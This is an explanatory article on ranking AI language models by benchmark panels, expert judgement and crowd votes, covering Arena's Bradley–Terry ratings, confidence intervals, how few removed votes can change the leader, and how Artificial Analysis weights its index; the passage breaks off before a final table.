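# Ranking AI models by expert judgement, crowd votes and benchmark panels

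## What does it mean to check a ranking of AI models against experts or a crowd?

Large language models are AI systems that write text, and now also carry out long tasks on a computer, in response to instructions in ordinary language. Many companies make them, and new versions appear within weeks of each other, so people who build, buy or regulate these systems use published rankings to see which models are ahead. The broadest rankings concern general capability, meaning whatever a model's scores on many different tasks have in common. Their makers combine scores from many standard tests, ask experts to judge the models' work, or collect votes from the public. These methods do not always produce the same order. How well two rankings match depends on what the experts or voters were judging and on how one measures a match.

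### Benchmarks, and why people want a single ranking

The standard test in this field is the benchmark. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a dataset combined with a metric, which a community of researchers adopts as a shared way to compare methods. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives GSM8K as an example. Its dataset is a set of grade-school word problems, its metric counts the answers that exactly match the key, and its makers designed it to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning.

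The practice began with buying computers. Raji and colleagues recount that in 1962 a company started publishing reports on how different machines performed on sample tasks, so buyers didn't have to compare each vendor's features one by one. By 1976 the US government was using mock programs of this kind in its own procurement. In the 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation adopted a similar method, in which competitors had public training data and a neutral referee scored their entries. Each of these tests only had to resemble one particular job.

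General capability is much harder to measure. Raji and colleagues argue that no dataset can represent it, because every dataset is finite and specific. They add that the makers of "general" benchmarks have tended to assemble whatever tasks were easy to get. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 12.3% took all their items from readily accessible datasets. They point out that scores on such items can mislead. For example, the AIME, a mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and a model's success on them would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

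A score can also mislead about the skill the benchmark tests. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) points out that a model may have seen the questions during training, the answer key may contain mistakes, and paraphrasing a question can change the result. Tests also become less useful as models improve. In September, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, from its index because models had saturated it, meaning that the scores no longer did much to distinguish the leading models.

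Two good tests can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Artificial Analysis's combined index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But it scored about 45 points lower on GDPval-AA v2, which is built from professional tasks in 44 occupations and uses a chess-style rating scale. It also took fewer steps on those tasks, averaging 24 against Sol's 45.

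People still want a single ranking because a company that needs one model cannot easily act on a dozen tables that disagree. VentureBeat says developers and enterprise buyers closely watch the rankings of Artificial Analysis. Willison (2025) wrote that billions in investment depended on the scores of Arena, a public voting site then called Chatbot Arena. Governments also have a stake. Kearns notes that wrong estimates of capability could lead hospitals to deploy systems too early, or hide the technology's effect on jobs from those who have to plan for it.

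### Three kinds of ranking

A benchmark panel combines the scores from a set of benchmarks into one score for general capability. The current version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index takes a weighted average of nine tests, covering knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. Every model works under the same conditions. The scores reflect such things as whether code passes its tests or an answer matches the key, over thousands of items, but not whether a real person would have wanted the answer. In AA-Briefcase, the index's test of long office projects, the model works through source files and can't ask questions or be told that it has misunderstood. The panel is also mainly in English, and Artificial Analysis reports performance in other languages separately. A panel still involves human judgement. Industry experts built the projects in AA-Briefcase, and the grading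 relies partly on model judges, which are language models that grade or compare answers in place of people.

For expert judgement, a study's organisers choose raters who have trained or worked in the task's field. A lawyer might compare two drafts of a contract, or a programmer two changes to the same piece of software. The rater normally sees the task and the finished answers, sometimes with a scoring guide, and can notice a plausible-sounding error or a missing step that any colleague would ask about. The rater usually cannot see the person who needed the work or what happened after delivery. Raters are also experts only in their own field, so a cardiologist would judge a bridge design as a layperson. Because qualified people's time costs money, these rankings often rely on few raters and few tasks.

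In a crowd vote, voters need no expertise. The best-known site for such votes is Arena, which was called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena until January 2026. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a visitor starts a comparison, called a battle, by typing a prompt. The visitor then reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one, and the models' names appear only after the vote. Arena's *How It Works* asks visitors to decide which answer "best fits your needs". According to Arena's *FAQ*, anyone may vote as often as they like, but only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the official ranking, which uses a statistical model to turn wins and losses into ratings.

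These crowd voters know what they wanted when they wrote the prompt, which few outside experts can know and no test can measure. But they have no answer key, and nobody checks their credentials or makes them verify a claim before they vote. Someone who asks about a topic they don't understand may have to judge the answer mostly by how it reads. Arena presents its openness as a merit, arguing that evaluation should reflect diversity and lived experience and "not just expert opinion".

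### The choice of criterion

Validating a ranking means comparing it with a criterion, an outside judgement or outcome that the ranking should match if it means what people take it to mean. The idea comes from psychological testing. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts a ruler, which measures length directly, with AI benchmarks, which measure abstract constructs indirectly. Psychologists had the same difficulty measuring personality, and developed the concept of construct validity, which is how far a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Agreement with a criterion is one form of evidence for construct validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) distinguishes concurrent evidence, where the score and the criterion are available at about the same time, from predictive evidence, where the score is used to predict how a system performs once people use it.

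There is rarely a trusted criterion for checking a ranking of AI models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers have properly validated few benchmarks, if any, so a new one can only be compared with others that may themselves be invalid. The paper therefore compares groups of benchmarks, using 53 models and 56 tests, and finds that some do not fit their labels. For example, BBQ, a test of social bias, includes this item: Maria and John often go to the gym together; who is strong? The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may one that simply reasons badly. Ranking the models by accuracy on BBQ produced an order more like those from reasoning tests than those from other tests of bias.

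The same study gives a reason to check a ranking against a different kind of criterion. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings more strongly than a shared subject did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Two multiple-choice tests may therefore agree partly because both are multiple-choice. That explanation is less plausible when a panel agrees with human raters who never saw its answer keys, so their agreement counts for more.

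Human raters can record correctness, usefulness in professional work, or liking, and much of the argument over rankings comes from confusing the three. Correctness is whether the answer is true or the code runs. Usefulness depends on how much someone in the job would still have to do before using the result. Liking is which of two answers a person prefers. Suppose a bakery owner asks two models whether the cost of a delivery van is tax-deductible. One gives the right rule in a single dense sentence. The other sets out a clear, friendly plan based on a rule that lapsed last year. Only the first answer is correct, but the owner, who cannot spot the error, may well prefer the second. An accountant who has to send the client a letter might want neither, since the first would still have to be turned into a letter and the second is wrong.

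A similar split appears in real scores. AA-Briefcase separately rates success on specific requirements, quality of analysis and quality of presentation. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra improved markedly over its predecessor on the first two but got worse at presentation, where the predecessor still led every other model. AI models judged the analysis and presentation, so the result isn't direct evidence about human raters. But it does show that which of the two OpenAI models ranks higher depends on what the rater is asked to judge.

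A check can therefore support only claims that its criterion bears on. If a panel's order matches the order of public votes, that is evidence that the panel tracks what voters like, but it would take a further argument to show that the panel also tracks sound legal work. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a philosophical account in which validity is a property of how a test's scores are interpreted or used, not of the test itself. On that account, the same votes could be good evidence of what a site's visitors prefer and poor evidence of which model gives safe medical advice.

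Neither expert verdicts nor crowd votes are ground truth by definition. An expert's verdict on correctness is only as good as the expert's knowledge and the time spent checking, and experts in the same field disagree. Crowd voters have authority on their own preferences but much less on other people's, and LMArena itself called human preferences "subjective, diverse, and complex". When experts and crowds disagree, someone may have made a mistake, or both groups may have judged well but judged different things.

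### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of battles on which two raters prefer the same answer. It has to be compared with the rate expected by chance. Two raters who toss coins will agree on half of all battles, so a rate of 60% is only 10 points above chance. If ties are allowed and the raters pick at random among the three options, they will agree 33% of the time. Chance agreement is higher when both raters favour the same kind of answer. For example, if each chooses the longer answer 80% of the time, independently and regardless of content, both will choose the longer one in 64% of battles and the shorter one in 4%, for an agreement rate of 68%.

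Chance-corrected measures take this baseline out. The most common is kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. An observed rate of 80% gives a kappa of 0.6 when chance would give 50%, but only about 0.38 when chance would give 68%. Cohen's kappa estimates $p_e$ from how often each rater picks each option, while Brennan and Prediger's treats all options as equally likely. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle more than two raters, missing ratings, and scales on which some disagreements are worse than others.

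Kappa values well below 1 are normal even among specialists. For their review of benchmarks, Bean and colleagues had 29 experts in machine learning and language processing answer a fixed set of questions about each paper, and 46 of the papers were reviewed twice. The mean Brennan-Prediger kappa was 0.524, which would correspond to raw agreement of about 76% on a question with two options. The experts were classifying papers rather than comparing models' answers, but they were working within their own field and from a common codebook.

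Kappa and alpha compare individual judgements. To compare two finished rankings, researchers generally use Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, which runs from −1 for exactly opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. When there are no ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose one source ranks four models 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks the same models 2, 1, 3, 4. The differences are −1, 1, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 2. That gives ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

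A ρ of 0.8 is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because a random ordering of four models would score at least that high one time in six (4 of the 24 possible orders). The coefficient is also the same wherever in the ranking two neighbouring models are swapped. Here the sources disagree about which model is best, which is probably what a buyer most wants to know, but swapping the bottom two would have given the same 0.8. In a list of twenty models, swapping the top two leaves ρ above 0.998. And because ρ uses only ranks, a tiny gap between two models counts as much as a wide one.

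Experts and crowd voters can also rank two models the same way while agreeing on individual battles no more often than chance. If experts prefer model A's answer to model B's in 70 of 100 battles and crowd voters prefer it in 60, both groups rank A first. But if their choices are otherwise unrelated, they will agree on only about 54 battles, the number expected by chance, and kappa is zero. When two models are close, the groups can agree on almost every battle and still rank the models differently. If experts prefer A in 48 of 100 battles, and the crowd prefers A in those 48 plus 4 more, they agree 96% of the time, but the crowd ranks A first and the experts rank B first.

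## How does an arena turn votes into a ranking?

Arena (2026) reports that visitors had cast 9,241,799 votes on 427 text models by November 22, 2026. Arena combines these votes into one list, where the leading model had 1,527 points and the second had 1,520. A 7-point lead means winning about 51 battles in 100, and when two models are closer than that, a few votes can decide which ranks higher.

### From a prompt to a counted vote

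Suppose a visitor asks two anonymous models for a three-day itinerary in Lisbon. The visitor can ask both models follow-up questions, and then either picks the better itinerary, declares a tie or presses a button marked "both are bad". The site's founders, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask for a comparison instead of a score because it is hard to get a large crowd to apply one grading scale, but anyone can compare two answers. Voters are unpaid, and LMArena has told them not to feel pressured to vote if they are unsure.

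The ranking method records only wins, losses and ties, so a "both are bad" vote counts the same as a tie between two excellent answers. Undecided votes are common, as the leading models have about a quarter fewer votes on the version of the leaderboard that Arena publishes without ties.

Chiang and colleagues favoured pairs of models whose results were still most uncertain, then weighted the votes so that frequent pairings didn't count for more. In a simulation, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate win rates to a given precision, while random pairing needed 6,800. To estimate the ratings themselves, random pairing needed only 5% more votes. Under Arena's policy, updated in April 2026, public models usually have equal chances of selection, with some adjustments. At least 20% of battles must be between two public models. In the rest, one model may be an unreleased one that a company is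 testing.

Arena doesn't count every vote. As Chiang and colleagues describe it, the system discarded conversations containing words such as "GPT" or "Anthropic", which might have revealed a model's identity, and an automatic check flagged about 3% of requests as unsafe. The team also tried a test for suspicious voters, which compares a person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models and flags anyone whose choices are too unusual to be explained by chance. They checked it on 25 ordinary users and 25 who had entered meaningless or repetitive prompts, such as "hi" a hundred times. At the stricter of two settings, the test flagged 13 of the 25 users with such prompts and one ordinary user.

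Arena also seems to remove some votes after counting them. In mid-November, its leaderboard listed 84,375 votes for Claude Opus 4.6 (High), where "High" is how much effort the model is set to put into an answer. The count had fallen to 84,188 by November 23 and to 84,109 a week later, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's results by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

### From votes to ratings

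Arena turns the remaining votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by the results of their matches. It gives each AI model a single rating, $R$, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance. A lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1, or about 91%. The gaps at the top of Arena's list are much smaller than that:

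| Rating gap | Expected share of wins | Direct battles needed to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 50.3% | about 116,000 |
| 15 points | 52.2% | about 2,100 |
| 100 points | 64.0% | about 50 |

The last column shows roughly how many battles it takes for a lead of that size to exceed the usual 95% margin of error. If there are no ties and the expected share of wins is $P$, the number is $(0.98/(P-0.5))^2$. Halving a small lead therefore roughly quadruples the number of battles needed.

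Arena uses maximum likelihood to find the ratings that would make the votes it received most probable. With two models, you can do this by hand. If A wins 60 of 100 battles, the best fit puts A ahead by 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or about 70 points. With hundreds of models, a computer adjusts all the ratings together. If we ignore the weights for uneven pairing, it stops when each model's expected number of wins against the opponents it met equals its actual number. Arena can also rank two models that have never met. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the formula predicts that A will beat C about 69% of the time.

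Ties need a special rule because the original formula covers only wins and losses. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Chatbot Arena counted each win or loss as two matches with the same result, and each tie as one win and one loss. This draws the ratings together: in mid-November the first and eighth models were 25 points apart with ties included and 31 points apart without them. The formula also determines only the differences between ratings, so Arena had to fix one rating by hand. It set Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, at 1,114. A rating of 1,527 therefore has meaning only in relation to other models' ratings.

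News reports often call these numbers Elo ratings, after the chess system that Arena used at first. Elo changes both players' ratings after every game, in proportion to how surprising the result was, so the order of the games matters. Suppose two models start at 1,000 points, the most a rating can move in one game is 32 points, and each model wins once. The first winner rises to 1,016 and the loser drops to 984. When the lower-rated model then wins, the result is more surprising, so the ratings move further and that model finishes 3 points ahead. The Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once and rates the two models as equal. Giving recent games more weight makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but a fixed version of an AI model should stay equally good over time. Chiang and colleagues say they switched because the Bradley–Terry ratings are better for statistical estimation.

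A more serious simplification is to give each model a single strength for all kinds of prompts. Chiang and colleagues sampled 30 prompts from each of several topics and used a model to judge the answers of GPT-4 against those of Llama 2 70B, an open model. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53.3% of those on film recommendations. Those win rates correspond to rating leads of about 585 points and 23 points. Both figures are rough because there were so few prompts, but the difference is too large to be due to chance in the sampling. An overall rating averages over the prompts visitors submit, so a change in the mix of prompts could reorder the ranking even if every model stayed the same.

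### Which of the top ten are really apart?

A rating is an estimate, and another set of votes from the same kind of visitors would give a slightly different one. Arena therefore publishes a confidence interval with each rating. By the usual convention, about 95 in 100 such intervals contain the rating that an unlimited number of votes would give. Chiang and colleagues calculate the interval with a method that remains valid for large samples even if the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't fit the votes exactly. Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many votes.

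These are the top ten text models for the week of November 23 to 29, from IT之家's summary, with the interval written out as a range:

| Place | Model | Rating | Range | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ± 10 | 1517–1537 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ± 5 | 1515–1525 | 28,856 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1512 ± 8 | 1504–1520 | 5,611 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1512 ± 6 | 1506–1518 | 17,102 |
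| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ± 6 | 1501–1513 | 18,959 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 ± 4 | 1500–1508 | 45,277 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ± 3 | 1500–1506 | 84,109 |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1502 ± 8 | 1494–1510 | 5,842 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1502 ± 5 | 1497–1507 | 22,920 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ± 4 | 1497–1505 | 64,030 |

Only 13 of the 45 pairs among the ten models have ranges that don't overlap. The ranges for Carbon and Argon are entirely above those of the six Claude models in places five to ten, and Muse Wonder's range is just above Claude Opus 4.7's. Neon, in third place, has a range that overlaps with all nine others. The votes support the claim that Google's two leading models are ahead of Anthropic's best, but they aren't enough to determine which Google model is better or to rank the six Claude models.

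Requiring that two models' ranges not overlap is a strict test that can miss real differences. The ranges for Carbon and Muse Wonder overlap by one point, but the 15-point gap between them is probably real, because it is larger than the margin of error on the difference, which is about 12 points (√(10² + 6²), if the two errors are independent). But comparing 45 pairs at the 95% level is likely to produce a few false alarms. Chiang and colleagues therefore use wider intervals for ranking, so that all the ratings are likely to fall within their intervals at once.

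Arena also gives each model a rank spread, the range of places consistent with the intervals. In mid-November the two leading models could each have ranked from first to third. Further down, where scores were closer together, the spreads were much wider. Kimi K3.1 Pro (Max), from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked 24th with 3,995 votes, and its spread ran from 9th to 50th.

Waiting won't necessarily settle which model is first. Argon's total rose by about 8,000 votes in the second half of November, but Carbon's fell from 4,273 to 4,255, so Carbon must have had few new battles, if any. The interval around Carbon's rating stayed at plus or minus 10 points. Small rating changes can also alter the order. Between November 23 and 30, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.2 swapped seventh and eighth place because Fable 5.2's rating fell from 1503 to 1502.

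The scores were even closer earlier in the autumn. In the first week of September, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5 first with 1507 points and the rest of the top ten at 1492 or above. With a spread of 15 points, the first model would beat the tenth in about 52 of 100 battles. By late November the spread had grown to 26 points, and the first model would win about 54.

### How few votes can change the leader?

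Huang and colleagues asked how many votes they would have to remove from an arena's data to change which model ranks first. Trying every subset would take too long, so they used an approximation. They fitted the ratings to all the votes, estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, and removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead. Then they refitted the ratings. Because the refit is exact, every reversal they report does happen. The method can miss cases, though, so a smaller set of votes may sometimes be enough.

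In a set of 57,477 historical votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two votes changed the leader. That is 0.0035% of the total. GPT-4-1106-preview moved up from second place and overtook GPT-4-0125-preview, a later version of the same model. In both of the deleted battles it had lost to a far weaker model, Vicuna-13B in one case (ranked 43rd) and StripedHyena-Nous-7B in the other (45th). Removing three votes was enough to change which models made the top five. Huang and colleagues ran the same check on other arenas, and on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions with expert raters:

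| Source of the battles | Judge | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | crowd | 2 of 57,477 | 0.0035% |
| Chatbot Arena | model judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | crowd | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | crowd | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | crowd | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
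| MT-Bench | model judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

These are worst cases, and losing votes at random has much less effect. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes 100 times, the leader stayed the same in 77 trials. On every other dataset, it stayed the same in all 100. When they repeated the worst-case check on rankings that treat models with overlapping confidence intervals as tied, it took the removal of 29 votes, or 0.05%, to change the set of models sharing first place on Chatbot Arena. Confidence intervals therefore help, but they don't remove the problem. They also assume that votes are independent draws from one population, which is doubtful when the same person can vote many times.

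Small gaps between scores explain much of the result. Suppose two models have met 10,000 times without a tie. If one leads by 100 points, then under the formula it should have won about 6,401 battles and lost 3,599, so putting it behind the other would require deleting 2,803 of its wins. For a 15-point lead the number falls to 433, and for a 2-point lead to 59.

A ranking is even easier to reverse when the deleted votes are upsets, because a vote moves a rating in proportion to the difference between the result and what the formula predicted. If a model had a 90% chance of winning and lost, that vote lowers its rating almost twice as much as a loss in an even match. Even so, deleting one such upset adds only about 0.15 points to the rating of a model with 5,000 battles and a typical win probability of 70%. If two deletions were enough to reverse the two versions of GPT-4, their ratings were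 probably within a fraction of a point of each other, too close for the votes to have shown which was better.

The percentage is also tiny partly because its denominator includes all the battles that neither of the leading models took part in. By the same rough arithmetic, deleting about 80 of Carbon's wins would bring it down to Argon's level on the November leaderboard. That is 2% of Carbon's own battles, but less than 0.001% of the votes on the site. The share of a model's own battles is more informative, and by that measure Carbon's lead looks weak but not absurdly so.

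Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons why MT-Bench's ranking was so much harder to change: its questions were written to separate models on core skills, and its raters were experts. Their own results suggest that the raters weren't the main reason, because changing the judge made much less difference than changing the set of battles. With a model judge in place of the experts, it still took 1.67% of MT-Bench's votes to change the leader. On Chatbot Arena, the ranking from a model judge's votes was almost as easy to change as the ranking from the crowd's.

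The questions may well matter, but MT-Bench also compared different models. It had only six, and its top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, came from different companies. Chatbot Arena had dozens, with two versions of one model at the top. Huang and colleagues found that a ranking is more fragile when the ratings are closer. Fragility also varies in sports rankings, which involve no raters or prompts. In their data, it took 17 of 109,892 NBA basketball games (0.015%) to change the top team, but 6 of 278 professional tennis matches (2.2%) to change the top player. Good questions could make a ranking sturdier by widening the gaps between models. Measuring their contribution would require ranking the same six models on both sets of prompts, which the published comparison doesn't do.

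Most of the remedies Huang and colleagues propose would make each vote more informative. Arenas could ask voters how confident they are, filter out prompts that don't distinguish between models, and send specialised prompts to voters who know the subject. Extra votes can distort a ranking as much as missing ones. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Min and colleagues, which found that a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top of the ranking. Commercial interests also matter more when models are this close, because a very small advantage can move a model up several places.

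### The company that runs the ranking

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It is now a company, and its customers include the developers whose models it ranks. Since September 2025 it has sold a service called AI Evaluations, which gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's visitors. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that the company had reached $100 million in annualized revenue, which is a recent rate projected over a full year. That was more than three times the December figure. Customers pay according to use, and Arena's chief executive has acknowledged that the income isn't recurring. *Arena AI Leaderboard Trustworthiness Explained* (lzwjava) reports that investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in early 2026, when it raised $150 million,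 but the article is AI-generated and so a weak source for the figure.

Arena has a conflict of interest, because a developer gains from a high place on the list and Arena gains from keeping that developer as a customer. But Arena also has a strong commercial reason to stay neutral. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, which is investment research, points out that the paid service depends on the same voters and credibility as the public ranking. If customers could buy a better place, the evaluations they pay for would lose their value too.

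Arena responds that the same rules apply to everyone. Only votes on anonymous models count, so a voter can't simply reward a favourite company by name. Under its policy, Arena allows every developer to test several variants of a model before release, and promises a public list of the models it has retired from battles. According to Arena's FAQ, a model tested under a codename joins the public leaderboard under its official name if the developer decides to release it and it meets the policy's requirements.

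Those rules make it harder to buy votes or a special exemption, but they do less to limit the advantage that comes from information. A developer that pays for a detailed account of what Arena's visitors like can train its next model to suit them, and the model may then rise in the ranking without anyone altering a score. Arena also shares some voters' feedback with developers, which it says helps them build better models. That aim is reasonable if a developer wants to serve those visitors' preferences, but sharing the feedback makes a high rating weaker evidence of quality for anyone else.

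Outsiders can check some of Arena's work by refitting the ratings to the votes it has made public, as Huang and colleagues did. But the Chatbot Arena dataset they used had 57,477 votes, while the current ranking is based on more than 9 million.

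## How is a panel of benchmarks turned into one score?

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a panel whose makers decide how much each test counts and then take a weighted average. Epoch AI, a research group, instead fits a statistical model that estimates each test's difficulty and each AI model's capability together. This method needs no explicit weights, but the choice of tests still affects which models rank highest.

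### Nine tests and their weights

Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index came out on October 27, 2026. A correction to the grading of one test made it version 5.0.1 in November. Its four categories count for 25% each:

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Private? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 91 tasks from long office projects | 15% | yes |
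| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 657 business workflows in simulated apps | 5% | yes |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 100 tasks on long professional documents | 5% | no |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 changes to open-source software | 15% | yes |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 computing jobs done by typed command | 10% | no |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 scientific research workflows | 15% | no |
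| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 40 research-level physics problems | 10% | yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics | 15% | yes |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 hard academic questions | 10% | no |

The 15% for AA-Omniscience is split into 10% for correct answers and 5% for avoiding wrong answers when the model could have declined to answer. The split reflects a judgement about how much caution should count relative to knowledge.

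A test's weight has little to do with its size. One CritPt problem is worth 0.25 points on the index, the same as 75 questions in the accuracy part of AA-Omniscience. The 91 tasks in AA-Briefcase come from only four simulated workplaces. Small tests also give imprecise scores. If we treat the 70 science tasks as a sample of those their makers could have chosen, a score of 60% has a standard error (the typical error due to which tasks happened to be chosen) of up to about 6 percentage points, or 0.9 points on the index. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57, so another set of similar tasks might well have reversed their order.

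Before averaging, Artificial Analysis has to put every result on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of the tests already produce a percentage. AA-Briefcase produces a rating like Arena's, which the company converts by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, with limits at 0 and 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the leader on that test at launch, had a rating of 1,812, which converts to 65.6%, or 9.8 of the 15 points available. A gain of 100 rating points adds 0.75 points to the index. The company freezes each model's rating on entry, so later arrivals don't change its score.

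Even a percentage score depends on how the benchmark gives credit. AutomationBench-AA scores a model by the share of objectives it completes, with zero for any task where it breaks a rule it had to follow. In September, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 68.5% on this measure, but the model completed every objective without breaking a rule in only 41.6% of workflows. GDP.pdf is stricter and gives an answer credit only if it meets every criterion. The best model at the launch of version 5 scored 33%, less than the same answers would have scored with partial credit.

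The company also has to choose the effort setting at which to test each model. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, but the highest cost about ten times as much per task. A high rank therefore applies to a model at a particular setting, which a buyer may not be willing to pay for.

### Why the weights are a judgement

Suppose model X scores 70 in knowledge work, 60 in coding, 40 in science and 50 in the general category, while model Y scores 50, 50, 60 and 56. With equal weights, X wins 55 to 54. If science counts for 35% and knowledge work for only 15%, with the other two still at 25%, Y wins 55 to 52. No measurement could show which weights are right, since a consultancy might reasonably prefer the first set and a physics department the second.

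Artificial Analysis has itself used three sets of category weights in 2026, according to the version history in its methodology. The last column applies them to the two imaginary models:

| Version | Knowledge work (earlier "Agents") | Coding | Science | General | X's lead over Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.0 |
| 4.1 (June) | 34% | 24% | 24% | 18% | 3.3 |
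| 4.2 and 4.3 (September) | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 2.2 |
| 5.0 (October) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.0 |

The weights of individual tests have changed more. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1 in June, it wanted the index to reflect more agentic work, in which a model takes many steps with tools. It gave a 20% weight to GDPval-AA, its test of professional tasks. By September that weight was down to 10%, and in October the company removed the test.

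Changing the weights can reverse the order of two models only if each is ahead on at least one test, which is usually true of the leading models. Claude Opus 5.5 led three of the nine tests in version 5, and five other models led the remaining six. Opus was 4 points ahead of Astra on FrontierCode and 4 points behind on Terminal-Bench-Science. These differences cancel out because the two tests each count for 15% of the score. Moving all of FrontierCode's weight to Terminal-Bench-Science would shift the comparison by 1.2 points in Astra's favour, enough to eliminate a lead of about one point.

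Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, each with its own weights. A hospital or law firm therefore has reason to consult the index for its field, even if it trusts every score in the general index.

### Saturated tests and private ones

The company also drops tests from the index. In June, before dropping GPQA Diamond, it removed another saturated test, IFBench, which measures how well models follow precise instructions. In version 5, it dropped three more: GDPval-AA, SciCode (programming for scientific problems) and AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents). It also replaced Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, with the cleaned-up HLE-Diamond, and swapped the original CritPt for a harder selection.

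Artificial Analysis did not give a separate reason for each change in version 5. In September, it said its interim updates were meant to bring the index closer to real-world problems, add private tests and reduce saturation. The move towards private tests is plausibly part of the reason for the October changes too. GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR and Humanity's Last Exam were all public, and together they made up 35% of version 4.3.

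A test is private here if its developers keep the questions or the answers from the companies whose models take it. Models are then less likely to have learned the answers in training. Artificial Analysis doubled the private share of the index to 40% in early September, then raised it to 45% later that month and to 60% with version 5. When it revised AA-Omniscience, it removed the 600 questions it had published.

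Keeping questions private prevents independent researchers from checking them for ambiguous wording or wrong answers. The company publishes samples from AA-Omniscience and AA-Briefcase, which helps, but researchers can't find every fault in the unpublished questions from a sample.

Making a test harder can also widen the gaps between models even if the models don't change. The CritPt selection began with 70 problems and left out the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. On the remaining 40, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61% and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45%. If both can solve all 30 easier problems, their scores on the full set would be about 78% and 69%, a gap of 9 points instead of 16.

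The choice of which benchmarks to keep therefore has large consequences, and no formula determines it. The day after the launch, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) wrote in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." Hill-climbing means raising a score step by step.

### How a new panel quadrupled a gap

The developers of an open-weight model publish its trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. On version 4.3 of the index, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. On version 5 the gap was 12 points, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46, but Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights. The best model whose weights were available was 26 points behind Claude.

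Four tests account for almost all of the 12 points. The scores come from Artificial Analysis, and the last column multiplies each difference by the test's weight:

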